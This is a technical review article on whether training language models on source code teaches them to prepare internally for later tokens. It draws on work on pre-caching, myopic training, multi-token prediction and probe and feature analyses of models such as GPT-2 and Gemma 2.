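# Does Training on Code Build Forward-Looking Computation in Language Models?

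## The claim and the ideas behind it

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train these models on very large collections of text, which now typically include source code, the instructions that programmers write in languages such as Python. The obvious purpose of including code is to teach the models to program, but many researchers suspect that it has other effects. Distant lines of a program often depend on each other, so one hypothesis is that a model that learns to predict code also learns to prepare internally for text it has not yet written. According to this hypothesis, the model still does so when it works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps by calling tools, such as a web browser or a file editor, and reading their results.

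A Python file might open by importing a charting library because code later in the file draws a chart. A model that predicts the import well may rely on a guess about code that is still hundreds of lines away. If training contains enough cases like this, the model might learn to make such guesses more generally.

The hypothesis has three links:

1. The reward link: on source code, a model predicts better if it prepares for later text.
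2. The structure link: training on code therefore builds internal structure that does the preparing.
3. The transfer link: that structure helps agents to plan in work that has nothing to do with programming.

Each link in the argument can be true even if the next is false. Preparation might be useful, but training might still not produce it, because the model is too small or because simpler cues, such as a file name or a comment at the top, work almost as well. A model might also form a good guess about the rest of a Python function but no comparable guess about later steps when it books a flight, if what it learned is specific to Python.

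These links are separate from the simpler claim that training on code raises a model's test scores, though people often merge them. Scores can rise even if all three links are false, because code could teach arithmetic, neat formatting, or the syntax that agents use to call tools. None of these skills requires a model to prepare for later text.

### Where the idea came from

The idea took shape in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In a blog post called *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, Fu, Peng and Khot (2022), working at the Allen Institute for AI, tried to trace the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models to their sources. One of those abilities was chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The original GPT-3 of 2020 could not do this, but two of its 2022 successors, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002, could.

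Fu and colleagues saw two main differences between the old models and the new: instruction tuning (further training on examples of requests and good responses) and training on code. An intermediate model, text-davinci-001, had the instruction tuning but was still much worse at chain of thought, so they thought code was the more likely explanation. Google's PaLM, whose training data was 5% code, could also do chain-of-thought reasoning. Fu and colleagues suggested that code might help because procedural programming resembles solving a task step by step, and object-oriented programming resembles breaking a complex task into simpler ones. They called the ability "likely to be a magical side product of training on code", but added that all of this was correlation and that there was "no hard evidence" of a cause.

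The caveat was justified because elimination works only if the list of differences is complete, and outsiders had to guess at much of how OpenAI trained its models. According to *Reading Notes of How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, a reader's summary of the post, code-davinci-002 very probably did not start from the original GPT-3.

After their main argument, Fu and colleagues briefly suggested that training on code might also help models handle long-term dependencies. This is the part of the post that matters most for internal preparation. They quoted Peter Liu of Google Brain, who had observed that "next token prediction for language is usually very local", while code often needs longer dependencies, for instance to close a bracket or to refer to a distant definition. Their summary table marks this effect as "probably". However, both of Liu's examples depend on earlier text, and neither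 requires the model to guess at text still to come. To close a bracket, for example, the model has to keep track of one that is already in the text.

Surveys then repeated the suggestion. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) also presented the link to reasoning as speculation, but stated as fact that code has "long-range dependencies and accurate execution logic". *Navigate through Enigmatic Labyrinth A Survey of Chain of Thought Reasoning* (2023) treated the origin of chain of thought as an open question but leaned towards code, because early models were trained on little code and lacked the ability, while later models had both, though they also differed from early ones in many other ways. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (January 2025) still called the link to reasoning speculation that needed more thorough verification. Papers have been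 less cautious in describing code itself. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), for example, lists "complex long-range dependencies" without qualification among the properties that distinguish code from natural language.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious version of the claim in *If LLM Is the Wizard, Then Code Is the Wand*. They note that code consists of ordered steps that must fit together or the program fails, and that it divides large jobs into functions with explicit boundaries. They argue that a model that learns to produce code therefore gets better at splitting problems into parts and working through them in order, including problems in ordinary language. In their view, agents need these skills to interpret instructions, break down goals, plan, act and correct themselves. They therefore credit "these profound capabilities of LLMs, brought by code" with the rise of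 language models as agents. They acknowledge that the benefit for chain of thought may be smaller in smaller models.

This is a serious case, but much of it does not depend on models preparing internally for later text. Besides better reasoning, Yang and colleagues list two benefits: code gives models a precise format for calling tools, and running code returns feedback that a model can use to correct itself. Both would help an agent that computed nothing beyond the next word. Their definition of code also includes mathematical formulas and predefined sets of commands, so their conclusions may not hold for ordinary program files alone.

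A different team, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), wrote without qualification in *Code to Think, Think to Code* that "training on code also bolsters planning and decision-making". One project they cite for this built a training set of two million examples, each with a prompt, a response and a plan written as code. A model trained on that set is trained directly on plans, so it could improve at planning even if training on ordinary source code had no such effect.

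Paul, Helm and colleagues (2026) think that existing collections of long text, including code repositories, often lack long-distance dependencies. In *OctoLong*, they therefore build training text for long documents and long agent tasks by following references from one software project into the libraries it uses. If they are right, the useful part of code is its long-distance dependencies, and the average code file may contain fewer of them than the surveys assume.

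A rival account is that agents may do well with code because of what it does while they are running, whatever effect it had during training. This account comes from *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems in which code is the medium an agent works in. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and feedback. An agent can run a program, inspect it when it fails and leave it on disk for the next step, so the program handles some of the storage and checking that the model would otherwise have to do. Fu and colleagues distinguish this from the model's internal abilities, and write that a model's latent reasoning is not itself code.

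### How a language model computes

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its basic training task, next-token prediction, is to predict each token from the tokens before it. For a text of tokens $t_1, t_2, \dots$, training adjusts the model to reduce

$$L = -\sum_i \log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next in the actual text. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a surprise costs a lot. As Yang and colleagues note in their 2024 survey, training on code uses this same objective. No term in it mentions planning. If code teaches a model to prepare, it does so because preparation lowers this sum.

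Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model has a long list of numbers called the hidden state (or residual stream), and each layer reads this list and adds to it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the representations generally become more abstract from layer to layer, and an "attention" mechanism picks out the most relevant parts of the input. In a language model, attention lets each position use the hidden states of earlier positions but not later ones, because during training the later text contains the tokens the model is learning to predict. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

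So a hidden state can be used to predict the next token, and it also remains available to every later position. The hypothesis is possible only because of this second use.

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model predicts tokens across a huge, varied collection of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set chosen for a purpose such as following instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs and a reward signal makes the good ones more likely; for code, the reward can come from running the program against tests. Some developers add "mid-training" between pretraining and fine-tuning, and *OctoLong* belongs there. "Training on code" can refer to any of these stages, and the model learns differently in each. The hypothesis is about learning from prediction. But agents in use today have usually gone through reinforcement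 learning too, which can reward successful planning directly, so it is hard to attribute any particular skill to predicting code.

### Preparing for later text

Forward-looking computation is any computation at one position that helps predict later positions. People most often confuse it with retrieval, which means using earlier text to predict the present token, as when a program repeats a variable name. Anticipation means using a guess about later text to choose the present token, as with the charting library. The term "long-range dependency" doesn't distinguish retrieval from anticipation. In an article about how models multiply, the University of Chicago explains the term as "storing information for later use", which implies that the computation happens at the early position, though with Liu's brackets most of the computation happens at the late one.

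When a hidden state contains information useful for later tokens, there are two explanations, called pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model uses computation that could have helped predict the next token to produce features that help only later, because training rewarded their later use. In breadcrumbs, the model computes only what it needs for the next token, and the same features happen to be useful later too. For example, recognizing that the code is inside a sorting function helps the model predict both the next token and one forty tokens later.

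Researchers use "lookahead" to mean information in a model's hidden state that can be used to predict text not yet written, whether or not the model uses it. They detect it with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from hidden states. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), for example, a probe takes the hidden state at one token and predicts a property the program will have up to 50 steps later, such as correctness.

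To test whether a model uses the information in a hidden state, researchers intervene by changing that state while the model runs and observing how the output changes. Changing a whole hidden state is crude, so many researchers first break it down into sparse features, which are directions in the hidden state that each stand for one concept, with only a few active at a time. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes how a team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this. They trained substitute components whose features were mostly inactive on any given input, looked at which inputs made each feature strongly active, and named the feature after what those inputs had in common. One feature stood for the word "rabbit". People choose these names by judgement, and researchers intervene partly to check them.

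Latent planning is the most demanding of these notions. The model must internally represent a later word or idea before writing it, and that representation must cause both the later output and the earlier words that lead up to it. A poet does something similar when choosing a rhyme first and then writing the line to reach it. The formal criteria are covered with the tests for planning inside models.

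### Written and unwritten plans

A plan that a model writes out differs from an unwritten one, which would have to be held in the model's hidden states. Modern reasoning models produce long chains of thought before they answer, and agents often keep a list of steps and tick them off. Following a written plan takes mostly retrieval, because the model can look back at the next step and carry it out. Anthropic was referring to unwritten plans when it wrote that models trained to output one word at a time "may think on much longer horizons".

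A model could have either kind of planning without the other. It could write excellent plans one plausible line at a time while representing little about how the list will end, or it could represent an endpoint internally and never mention it. This matters for the history above because Fu and colleagues set out to explain chain of thought, which is written. Even if they were entirely right about the source of that ability, the structure link would still be an open question.

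Each kind of evidence on the claim has limits. Analysis of the training signal can establish that preparing for later text would help a model on code, but the model may not have learned to do it. Comparisons between existing models are weak evidence of cause. As Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) explain in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, developers often keep their training data secret, and even when a code model has an open counterpart trained without the extra code, the code model has usually trained on more text in total. Experiments that vary the code share, the fraction of training tokens that are source code, avoid these problems if they keep the total number of tokens fixed. They can show that code caused a change in scores, though the change may have nothing to do with lookahead. Altering the code, for instance by scrambling it, helps identify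 which property of code matters. Probes can detect information about later text, and interventions can show that a model uses it in the cases tested, but neither shows whether training on code is the cause unless researchers compare models that differ only in their training data. Results on agent tasks are the closest to what forecasters care about, but they combine the effects of many things, including internal lookahead, written plans, reinforcement learning and a good harness.

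## What source code asks of a model that predicts the next token

The reward link is the claim that preparing for later text helps a model predict code. The usual argument for it is that distant parts of a program depend on each other. But when a model predicts the later of two dependent parts, retrieving the earlier one is enough. Anticipation can help only when the model is predicting the earlier part, so the strength of the argument depends on how much of the difficulty in predicting code lies there.

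### A short program, token by token

This Python program reads a table of sales and prints the average price:

```python
import csv

def average(path, column):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    with open(path) as f:
        for row in csv.DictReader(f):
            total += float(row[column])
            count += 1
    return total / count

print(average("sales.csv", "price"))
```

If every word, number, quoted string and symbol counts as one token, the program has 59. (Real models cut text up somewhat differently.)

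A model has to anticipate later code as early as the second token. After `import`, it has to choose among Python's many libraries, and the reason for choosing `csv` only appears in the loop. The function's name and its two parameters also come before the code that explains them. A parameter called `column`, for example, is pointless unless the body picks out a column. The lines `total = 0` and `count = 0` are there because a loop will add to them, but by this point a model doesn't need to guess much. The name `average` is already in the text, and a function with that name almost has to add things up and count them.

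From `with` onwards, nearly everything depends on earlier text. The program opens `path`, calls `csv`, reads from `f`, adds to `total` and divides by `count`, and all of these names appear earlier. Ten of the 59 tokens repeat an earlier name and seven more close a bracket, which makes seventeen cases of retrieval. By comparison, the program introduces six names well before using them: `csv`, `average`, `path`, `column`, `total` and `count`. All six are also among the ten repeats, so each is a single dependency that calls for anticipation when the name is introduced and retrieval when it is used. Most of the remaining tokens follow from Python's grammar and the tokens next to them. A few, such as `"sales.csv"`, depend on facts outside the program.

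Researchers' examples of long-range dependencies also mostly involve retrieval. *A deep language model for software code* (Dam, Tran and Pham, 2016) gives the examples of `try` and `catch` in Java, and of opening a file and later closing it. It describes the problem as one of memory, in which the network should store the fact that a file is open until the code closes it. The paper compares a simple recurrent network with an LSTM, a type of network designed to retain information for longer. The LSTM's advantage grew from 4.7% on sequences of 10 tokens to 27.2% on sequences of 500. Memory clearly helps with code, although the longer sequences also gave both networks more text to learn from.

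*Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of a much longer dependency. A function that builds an image-recognition network stores the time in `start_time` on its first line and subtracts it in a message at the end, over a thousand tokens later. `start_time` is easy to predict in the message, because the function stored only one time, but harder to predict on the first line, where doing so might involve anticipating the message. A model could also have learned that slow functions often begin by starting a timer.

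The order of a function call and its definition also affects retrieval. Assogba and Ren (2024), in *Evaluating Long Range Dependency Handling in Code Generation LLMs*, gave models long prompts in which one function called another that returned a random string, then asked for the string. Most models did worse when the call came before the definition. Accuracy fell by as much as 44.9% for StarCoderBase-7B and 12.3% for GPT-4o. The function names were random, so no model could have anticipated the definition, and the models had the whole program in context when they answered. The test therefore shows that models of that period had difficulty even connecting a call to a definition that came later in the prompt, but it doesn't show whether they could anticipate one.

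### What a good guess is worth

Suppose that fifty libraries are equally likely after `import`. The right one has a probability of 1/50, and predicting it costs $\log_2 50$, or about 5.6 bits (the unit of the training loss when logarithms are in base 2). Now suppose that a comment above the import allows the model to infer the program's purpose, which raises the probability of the right library to 1/2. The cost falls to one bit, a saving of

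$$\log_2 \frac{1/2}{1/50} = \log_2 25 \approx 4.6 \text{ bits.}$$

This is a large reduction in loss for one token, but it occurs only when the guess is right. If the model's confidence is justified, the guess is wrong half the time. The right library is then one of 49 that share the remaining probability equally, and the loss is about 6.6 bits, one more than before. On average, the loss falls by about 1.8 bits.

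Retrieval can save more bits, and more reliably. If looking back raises the probability of `csv` in the loop from 1/50 to 0.95, the model saves about 5.6 bits and will rarely be wrong. The short program above has ten such repeats. These probabilities are illustrative, but they show why a model could become good at code mostly by looking back at earlier tokens.

The chain rule of probability shows where the savings fall. Let $x$ be the import and $y$ the later code that uses it. Then

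$$\log p(x, y) = \log p(x) + \log p(y \mid x).$$

The first term does not contain $y$, so the model has to predict the import from the text before it. The information that the import and the later code share reduces the loss only in the second term, when the model reaches the later code. The model can therefore anticipate later code only by inferring it from earlier text. With no comment, file name or other context, even a perfect model could predict the import only from how popular each library is. Training can still favour computation at $x$ that helps only at $y$, which is called pre-caching.

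A lower loss on an import statement does not prove that the model represented the code that comes later. One model might work out roughly what the program will do and predict `csv` for that reason. Another might have learned that `csv` often follows the word "sales" in a comment. If both models give `csv` a probability of 1/2, they have the same loss on that token.

The rule also explains how a model can appear to plan when it writes its own programs. It might import `csv` only because the library is common, then write code that reads a table because `csv` is now in the text. The finished program would look as if the model had already planned to read a table when it wrote the import.

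### How far dependencies reach

Software engineers often measure distance by a program's structure. A parser turns code into a syntax tree, in which the parts of an expression are close together and separate statements are further apart. Wu and colleagues tested whether models represent distances in this tree, but only distances of 2 to 6 steps. Another measure uses data flow, which *GraphCodeBERT* (2020) defines as a graph of where each variable's value comes from. In this graph the two uses of `start_time` are one step apart, despite the thousand tokens between them. Conversely, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Dependency-Aware Code Naturalness* that neighbouring lines may be independent of each other. These measures show that code contains long dependencies, but not how common those dependencies are or how much they help prediction.

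Mutual information is closer to what is needed. It measures how many bits knowing one piece of text saves, on average, in predicting another. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) measured about 2 bits between neighbouring bytes and 0.1 to 0.5 bits between bytes 512 apart in Wikipedia articles in six languages. (A byte is one character in plain English text.) They published no curve of mutual information against distance for code.

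Even for prose, researchers disagree about what this measure shows. *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) found that it almost levels off after ten characters, and argued that it is not always a good way to detect long-range structure. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, warned that correlation between distant characters does not imply that one depends directly on the other, since both might, for instance, reflect the article's topic. Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, found that the long-range information in their Wikipedia sample came mostly from syntax resembling HTML, the markup language of web pages. That fits the idea that code-like text has strong links between distant characters, but closing an HTML tag, like closing a bracket, is retrieval.

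One comparison does favour code. *Fractal Patterns May Illuminate the Success of Next-Token Prediction* (Alabdulmohsin, Tran and Dehghani, 2024) used a Google model to calculate how surprising each token was in the first 2,000 or so tokens of long documents, then calculated the Hurst parameter, which is 0.5 if surprises are scattered at random and higher if they come in long runs. Code from GitHub scored 0.79, the highest of eight kinds of text, against 0.74 for Wikipedia and 0.68 for general web pages. Lists of unrelated mathematics questions scored 0.50. But the parameter measures how surprises cluster, not how far back the text that explains them is. A file that alternates between boilerplate and unusual logic could score high without any distant dependencies.

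*Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. It measures how much better language models predict the next 32 tokens when given more of the preceding text. In books and scientific papers, every doubling of the context helped, up to the longest contexts tested, but each helped about a fifth less than the one before. At the starts of functions, classes and similar units in 228 Python and Rust projects, each doubling helped about equally up to roughly 1,000 bytes, or a few dozen lines, and after that the benefit declined.

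Code differs from prose in how its useful context is spread out, most clearly over the first few dozen lines. But distant context kept helping in books too, which weakens the contrast that started the discussion in 2022, between local prediction in language and distant dependencies in code. The result also doesn't separate retrieval from anticipation. A model might predict the start of a function better because it retrieves a name from the context or because it has inferred what the function is for. Lufkin and colleagues placed each file after the files it imports, so definitions usually came before their uses, which favours retrieval.

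They also measured how much a stretch of prose reveals about the next stretch of the same length. That amount limits how much any model could predict, and it grew more slowly than the length of the text. For books, doubling the length of both stretches raised it by only about half, so a model can predict a smaller share of a longer stretch.

### Training models to predict several tokens at once

The ordinary loss at one position covers only the next token, so some researchers have added terms for later tokens. In multi-token prediction, the model has to predict the next several tokens from a single position, without seeing the ones in between. If training on code already made models prepare for later tokens as much as would be useful, multi-token prediction should improve them little.

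The best-known test is by Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*. They offered a tentative explanation of why it might help, based on entropy, the average number of bits needed to predict something. Let $X$ be the next token, $Y$ the one after it, and $I(X;Y)$ the information they share. Ordinary training at the position before $X$ reduces

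$$H(X) = H(X \mid Y) + I(X;Y),$$

while training on both tokens at once also reduces

$$H(Y) = I(X;Y) + H(Y \mid X).$$

The shared information is part of both quantities, so it counts twice, and training puts more weight on tokens that matter for what follows. Gloeckle and colleagues call these tokens choice points. When a model predicts four tokens at a time, a choice point receives a weight of 10 and an inconsequential token receives a weight of 4. The import in the short program is plausibly a choice point, though its effects appear far more than four tokens later.

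They trained models of six sizes on code, from 300 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), using the same number of parameters for both methods at each size. Multi-token prediction improved on next-token prediction only in the larger models, and it made the small ones worse. At 13 billion parameters, it solved 12% more problems on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP, two sets of programming exercises. At 7 billion, predicting four tokens at a time raised the share of MBPP problems solved on the first attempt from 30.0% to 33.8%. With five times as much training, the MBPP gain shrank to 2.4 points, and a small gain on HumanEval disappeared.

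The prose models all had 7 billion parameters, so we can't tell from this work whether size has the same effect for prose as for code. Predicting two tokens made no difference on six standard benchmarks, and predicting four made the results slightly worse. Both improved summaries. On mathematics word problems, predicting two tokens helped after 200 billion tokens of training but hurt after 500 billion. These results don't establish that preparing for later tokens helps more with code than with prose, because the code models had to write programs while the six prose benchmarks were mostly multiple choice. When the prose models had to write, they sometimes gained as well.

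In another experiment, they tested retrieval separately by training small models on children's stories and checking whether the models could complete an invented name that had appeared earlier. Training to predict two tokens helped models of up to 30 million parameters but gave no advantage at 100 million. Ordinary next-token training was enough to teach models of that size to retrieve the name from earlier text, even though they are far smaller than the models in use today.

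Later work has confirmed the problem with small models. *KORMo* (2025), a project to build an open Korean model, tried multi-token prediction on English web text at one billion parameters and dropped it because ordinary training did better on several tests. Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026) found a partial explanation in *LightMTP*. They trained models of about 1.5 billion parameters on web text and used probes to predict later tokens from the hidden states. Multi-token methods generally made later tokens easier to predict this way, but made the models worse at predicting the next token. At this size, preparing for later text seems to compete with next-token prediction, which is what ordinary training rewards.

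The same models did better when the task required planning. In Countdown, a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. A model with ordinary training solved 46.4% of problems with new targets, and one trained with a version of Gloeckle's method that predicted eight tokens solved 58.9%. A model trained with Czinczoll and colleagues' method, which predicts later hidden states instead of tokens, solved 56.7% and avoided most of the losses on general benchmarks.

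A path-finding puzzle called the star graph shows most clearly why multi-token training helps with planning. Several paths lead out from a centre, and the model has to write the one that reaches a given end. Choosing the first step requires knowing where each path goes, but after that the model can follow the connections. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that multi-token training leads a simplified two-layer transformer to start from the end and trace the path backwards. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues at Apple, 2026) also reports large gains on mazes and Sudoku from training models to work through several future steps internally before choosing a token.

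All this suggests that ordinary next-token training misses some useful preparation, at least in small models and on puzzles that depend on the first move. Models trained this way still learn some preparation, though. *On Multi-Token Prediction for Efficient LLM Inference* found that they can predict several tokens ahead to some extent, and that larger models do it better. But their hidden layers were so specialized for the next token that it was difficult to add components to predict later ones. Training the whole model together with those components only partly solved the problem.

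## How training builds features for later tokens, and which of them concern code

Next-token prediction scores a model on one token at a time, but training can still produce computations that help only many tokens later, because attention connects each prediction to the hidden states before it.

### How a later loss changes an earlier computation

Suppose a model is training on the short program that averages prices. When it reaches `csv` in the loop, it can attend to the hidden states from the line `import csv`. Each layer computes a key and a value from each earlier hidden state. The key helps determine how much weight that state receives, and the value is the information passed on. The prediction in the loop therefore depends partly on what the model computed at the import.

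Training improves the model using the gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each parameter would change the loss. Backpropagation finds the gradient by working backwards from the loss through every calculation that contributed to it. From the loss in the loop, it goes back through attention to the hidden states at the import, and then to the parameters that produced them. Training then adjusts those parameters so that similar hidden states will be more useful to later positions.

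Let $\ell_j$ be the loss on the prediction made at position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ be the model's parameters as it uses them at position $i$. The model has the same parameters at every position, so the whole gradient is a sum over positions:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_i \Big[ \underbrace{\nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_i}_{\text{next token}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j>i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j}_{\text{later tokens}} \Big]$$

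The next-token term improves the prediction at position $i$, while the later-token terms change the computation there to improve predictions at later positions. These later-token terms are the ones that can produce pre-caching.

### Training without the later-token terms

Researchers had found with probes that hidden states contain some information about tokens beyond the next one, but either pre-caching or breadcrumbs could explain this. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) separated the two explanations by deleting the later-token terms from the gradient, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still learn to use earlier hidden states, but the loss on a later token cannot change how the model computes them, so any information in them that helps predict later tokens must be breadcrumbs. The difference in loss between a myopic model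 and a normal one, which they call the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

They began with an artificial task that needs pre-caching. At each position $n$ the model receives a random number $x_n$. With probability $p$ it has to output

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}),$$

which depends only on the ten previous numbers, and otherwise it just repeats $x_n$. A two-layer transformer can solve this by calculating $\sin(10\,x_n)$ in its first layer as soon as $x_n$ arrives, although the result is no use for the present output, and adding up ten stored results in its second layer. Without stored results, it would have to collect ten raw numbers and work out all ten sines in a single layer, which is much harder for a network of that size.

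Normal training produced the solution that stores results. Probes found the sine of the current number in the hidden state after the first layer, and the sines of the previous ten after the second. The normal models had losses between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on $p$, while the myopic models had losses between 0.97 and 1.26. A model that always outputs zero would have a loss of 1.26. With normal training, the model stored the sines even when $p$ was 0.01 and about 90% of them were never needed.

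In ordinary language the effect was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models with the GPT-2 architecture on passages of 64 tokens. The normal model reached a loss of 3.28, the myopic model 3.40, and a third model that could not use earlier positions 5.33. Access to earlier positions thus lowered the normal model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model achieved 94% of that reduction. At this size, breadcrumbs explain most of what a model gains from its earlier hidden states.

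To measure how much preparing for later tokens worsened the normal model's next-token predictions, Wu and colleagues froze its hidden states and trained a second model to predict the next token from them. The second model did not need to prepare anything itself. Its loss was 3.26, so preparation raised the normal model's loss by only about 0.02. On passages from books, the myopic model was slightly better at the very beginning and then fell behind, as one would expect if preparation makes early predictions slightly worse and later ones better.

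Pre-caching seems to matter more in larger models. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap grew with size from 70 million upwards. However, they started these runs from models already trained normally, because their dataset was too small to train the large ones from scratch. Those models may already have depended on pre-caching, so some of the gap could come from the disruption of switching them to myopic training.

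These language experiments all used 64-token sequences. The averaging program, at 59 tokens, would barely fit, and an import would not fit in the same sequence as code that uses it hundreds of lines later. Wu and colleagues also did not report the gap separately for code, so their results do not show whether code leads to more pre-caching than prose does.

Their figure of 0.02 suggests that preparing for later tokens hardly interferes with predicting the next one. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) found more interference in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*. They changed the transformer to give each token two positions, one that reads the token and stores information for later, and another that predicts the next token. Later tokens can always use the storing positions, but can use a predicting position only within a short window, usually 64 tokens. Most of the training signal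 from later tokens therefore goes to the storing positions.

The modified transformer had a lower loss than a standard one at every size from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and the gap grew with size from 0.042 to 0.068. Part of this gap came from the extra computation. A control model with the same number of extra positions, but with storage and prediction combined in one of them, improved on the standard model by 0.021 to 0.048. The rest seems to come from separating storage from prediction.

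The two results are compatible. Wu and colleagues measured how much next-token accuracy a trained model lost by preparing for later tokens. This measure leaves out any preparation the model never learned because it competed with next-token prediction for the same hidden state. Monea and colleagues trained only on educational web pages, so their results don't show whether this competition is stronger on code.

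### Where a feature gets its training signal

A myopia gap describes a whole model. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, asked instead why a model learns a particular feature at a position where it does not help with the next token. They chose one hidden state at a time and divided the gradient into three parts:

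- The direct part comes from the loss on the next token and passes through that hidden state.
- The pre-cached part comes from the losses on later tokens and also passes through that hidden state.
- The shared part does not pass through that hidden state at all.

The three parts add up exactly to the full gradient. The shared part matters because the model applies the same parameters at every position. If the information that a line is inside a loop helps prediction at the end of the line, the model may also compute it at the start, where it doesn't help, because the same parameters operate there. A feature can therefore look like preparation even though its usefulness at later positions did not cause the model to compute it early.

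Rofin and colleagues tested the division on an artificial task called Conditioned Majority. The model receives ten random tokens drawn from a vocabulary of three, then must output the token that most often came right after A. In the sequence A B C A B A C B A B, the answer is B. In the natural two-layer solution, the first layer marks every position where the previous token was A, and the second counts the tokens at those positions. During the first ten tokens, the marks don't help predict the next token, because it is random.

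Models with normal training got the first output token right 99% of the time, compared with 76% for myopic models. Myopic training did no harm on an easier version, in which the answer was the most common token so far and one layer was enough. Even on Conditioned Majority, though, the normal model's marks did not clearly come from the pre-cached part. They clearly did only when Rofin and colleagues gave the model separate parameters for the first ten positions, so that those positions could not inherit features learned for the output. The researchers suspect that the ordinary model had learned a less reliable shortcut.

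Rofin and colleagues then trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The myopic models had a loss of 3.29 and the normal ones 2.53. This gap of 0.76 is about six times the gap Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2, even though the models were much smaller. The two experiments differed in text, amount of training and method. In Wu and colleagues' version of myopic training, a later loss can still adjust the parameters that turn earlier hidden states into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues blocked that signal too, which makes it harder for a model to learn what information to pass on. Some of their larger gap may therefore come from poor retrieval rather than missing preparation.

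To find out which features depended on pre-caching, the researchers trained each model twice. After the first run, they used probes to find the direction in the hidden state that represented each feature. They then repeated the run with the same starting parameters and data order, and recorded how far each part of the gradient moved the feature towards its final form. Features for parts of speech and grammatical roles came mainly from the direct part, and probes could read them about as well in myopic models. In the middle layers, the pre-cached part was larger for a feature that represented how far through the original story a token was. Pre-caching therefore seems unnecessary for basic grammar but necessary for at least one property of the story as a whole.

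The same method showed how important shared parameters can be. Rofin and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some pieces on the board have no effect on which moves are legal next, but probes could still recover their colours better than chance. For these pieces, the estimated influence was between 0.55 and 3.05 for the pre-cached part and between 2.93 and 9.91 for the shared part. Most of the model's information about them was apparently a by-product of computations useful elsewhere.

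### Code features in a larger model

Training a large model twice would be too expensive, so for Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters, Rofin and colleagues used a substitute. They removed a feature $w$ from the hidden state at position $i$ and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If $d_j$ is the change in the predicted probabilities for the token at position $j$, then

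$$Q(w) = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}.$$

A feature with a $Q$ of 2 has twice as much combined effect on later tokens as on the next one. Rofin and colleagues show that, under some approximations, $Q$ estimates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence around the finished model. $Q$ does not identify which part of the gradient created the feature earlier in training.

They calculated $Q$ for 14,565 sparse features in one layer, using the texts that activated each feature most strongly and the ten tokens that followed. Features connected with code turned up at both extremes:

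| What activates the feature | $Q$ |
|---|---|
| Class and method definitions | 13,710.8 |
| Web development, especially dependencies and library management | 6,946.1 |
| Code structure and control flow | 3,308.5 |
| Software licensing terms | 1,853.5 |
| Compiler directives and warnings | 0.013 |
| The article "An" | 0.011 |
| French pronouns | 0.006 |
| HTML or CSS that refers to scripts and stylesheets | 0.002 |

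Across all the features, the standard deviation of the logarithm of $Q$ was 1.63 for those related to formal structure and 1.23 for the rest. A typical formal feature therefore has a $Q$ about 5.1 times higher or lower than the middle value, compared with 3.4 times for other features. So although many code features act mainly on later tokens, many others act almost entirely on the next one.

Rofin and colleagues suggest that pre-caching helps with tasks such as parsing code, where a model must track nested structure. That is plausible, but the formal group in their comparison included mathematics, syntax and the structure of text as well as code. A language model chose the group's members from descriptions that another language model had written.

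The ratio can also be misleading because it becomes very large when removing a feature hardly changes the prediction of the next token. In code, the next token is often almost certain, such as the colon after a function's closing bracket. A $Q$ in the thousands may therefore mean that the next token was easy to predict, not that the feature had an unusually large effect on later tokens.

A second experiment supported the connection between code and high $Q$. Rofin and colleagues steered the model by strengthening one feature at every position while it wrote short texts without a prompt. Features with a high $Q$ led the model to write more code and punctuation than average, while features with a low $Q$ had no such effect. But when they divided the features by how much code they produced under steering, the spread of $Q$ was nearly the same in both halves, at 1.48 and 1.43. Steering also shows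 only that a feature makes the model write code, which any feature that represents being in a program would do.

### Delayed effects without lookahead

Rofin and colleagues found that features acting mainly on the next token contributed more to lookahead than features acting mainly on later tokens, which have a higher $Q$. They trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places ahead from Gemma's hidden states, then measured how closely each feature aligned with the directions the map relied on most. This alignment correlated negatively with $Q$ at every distance.

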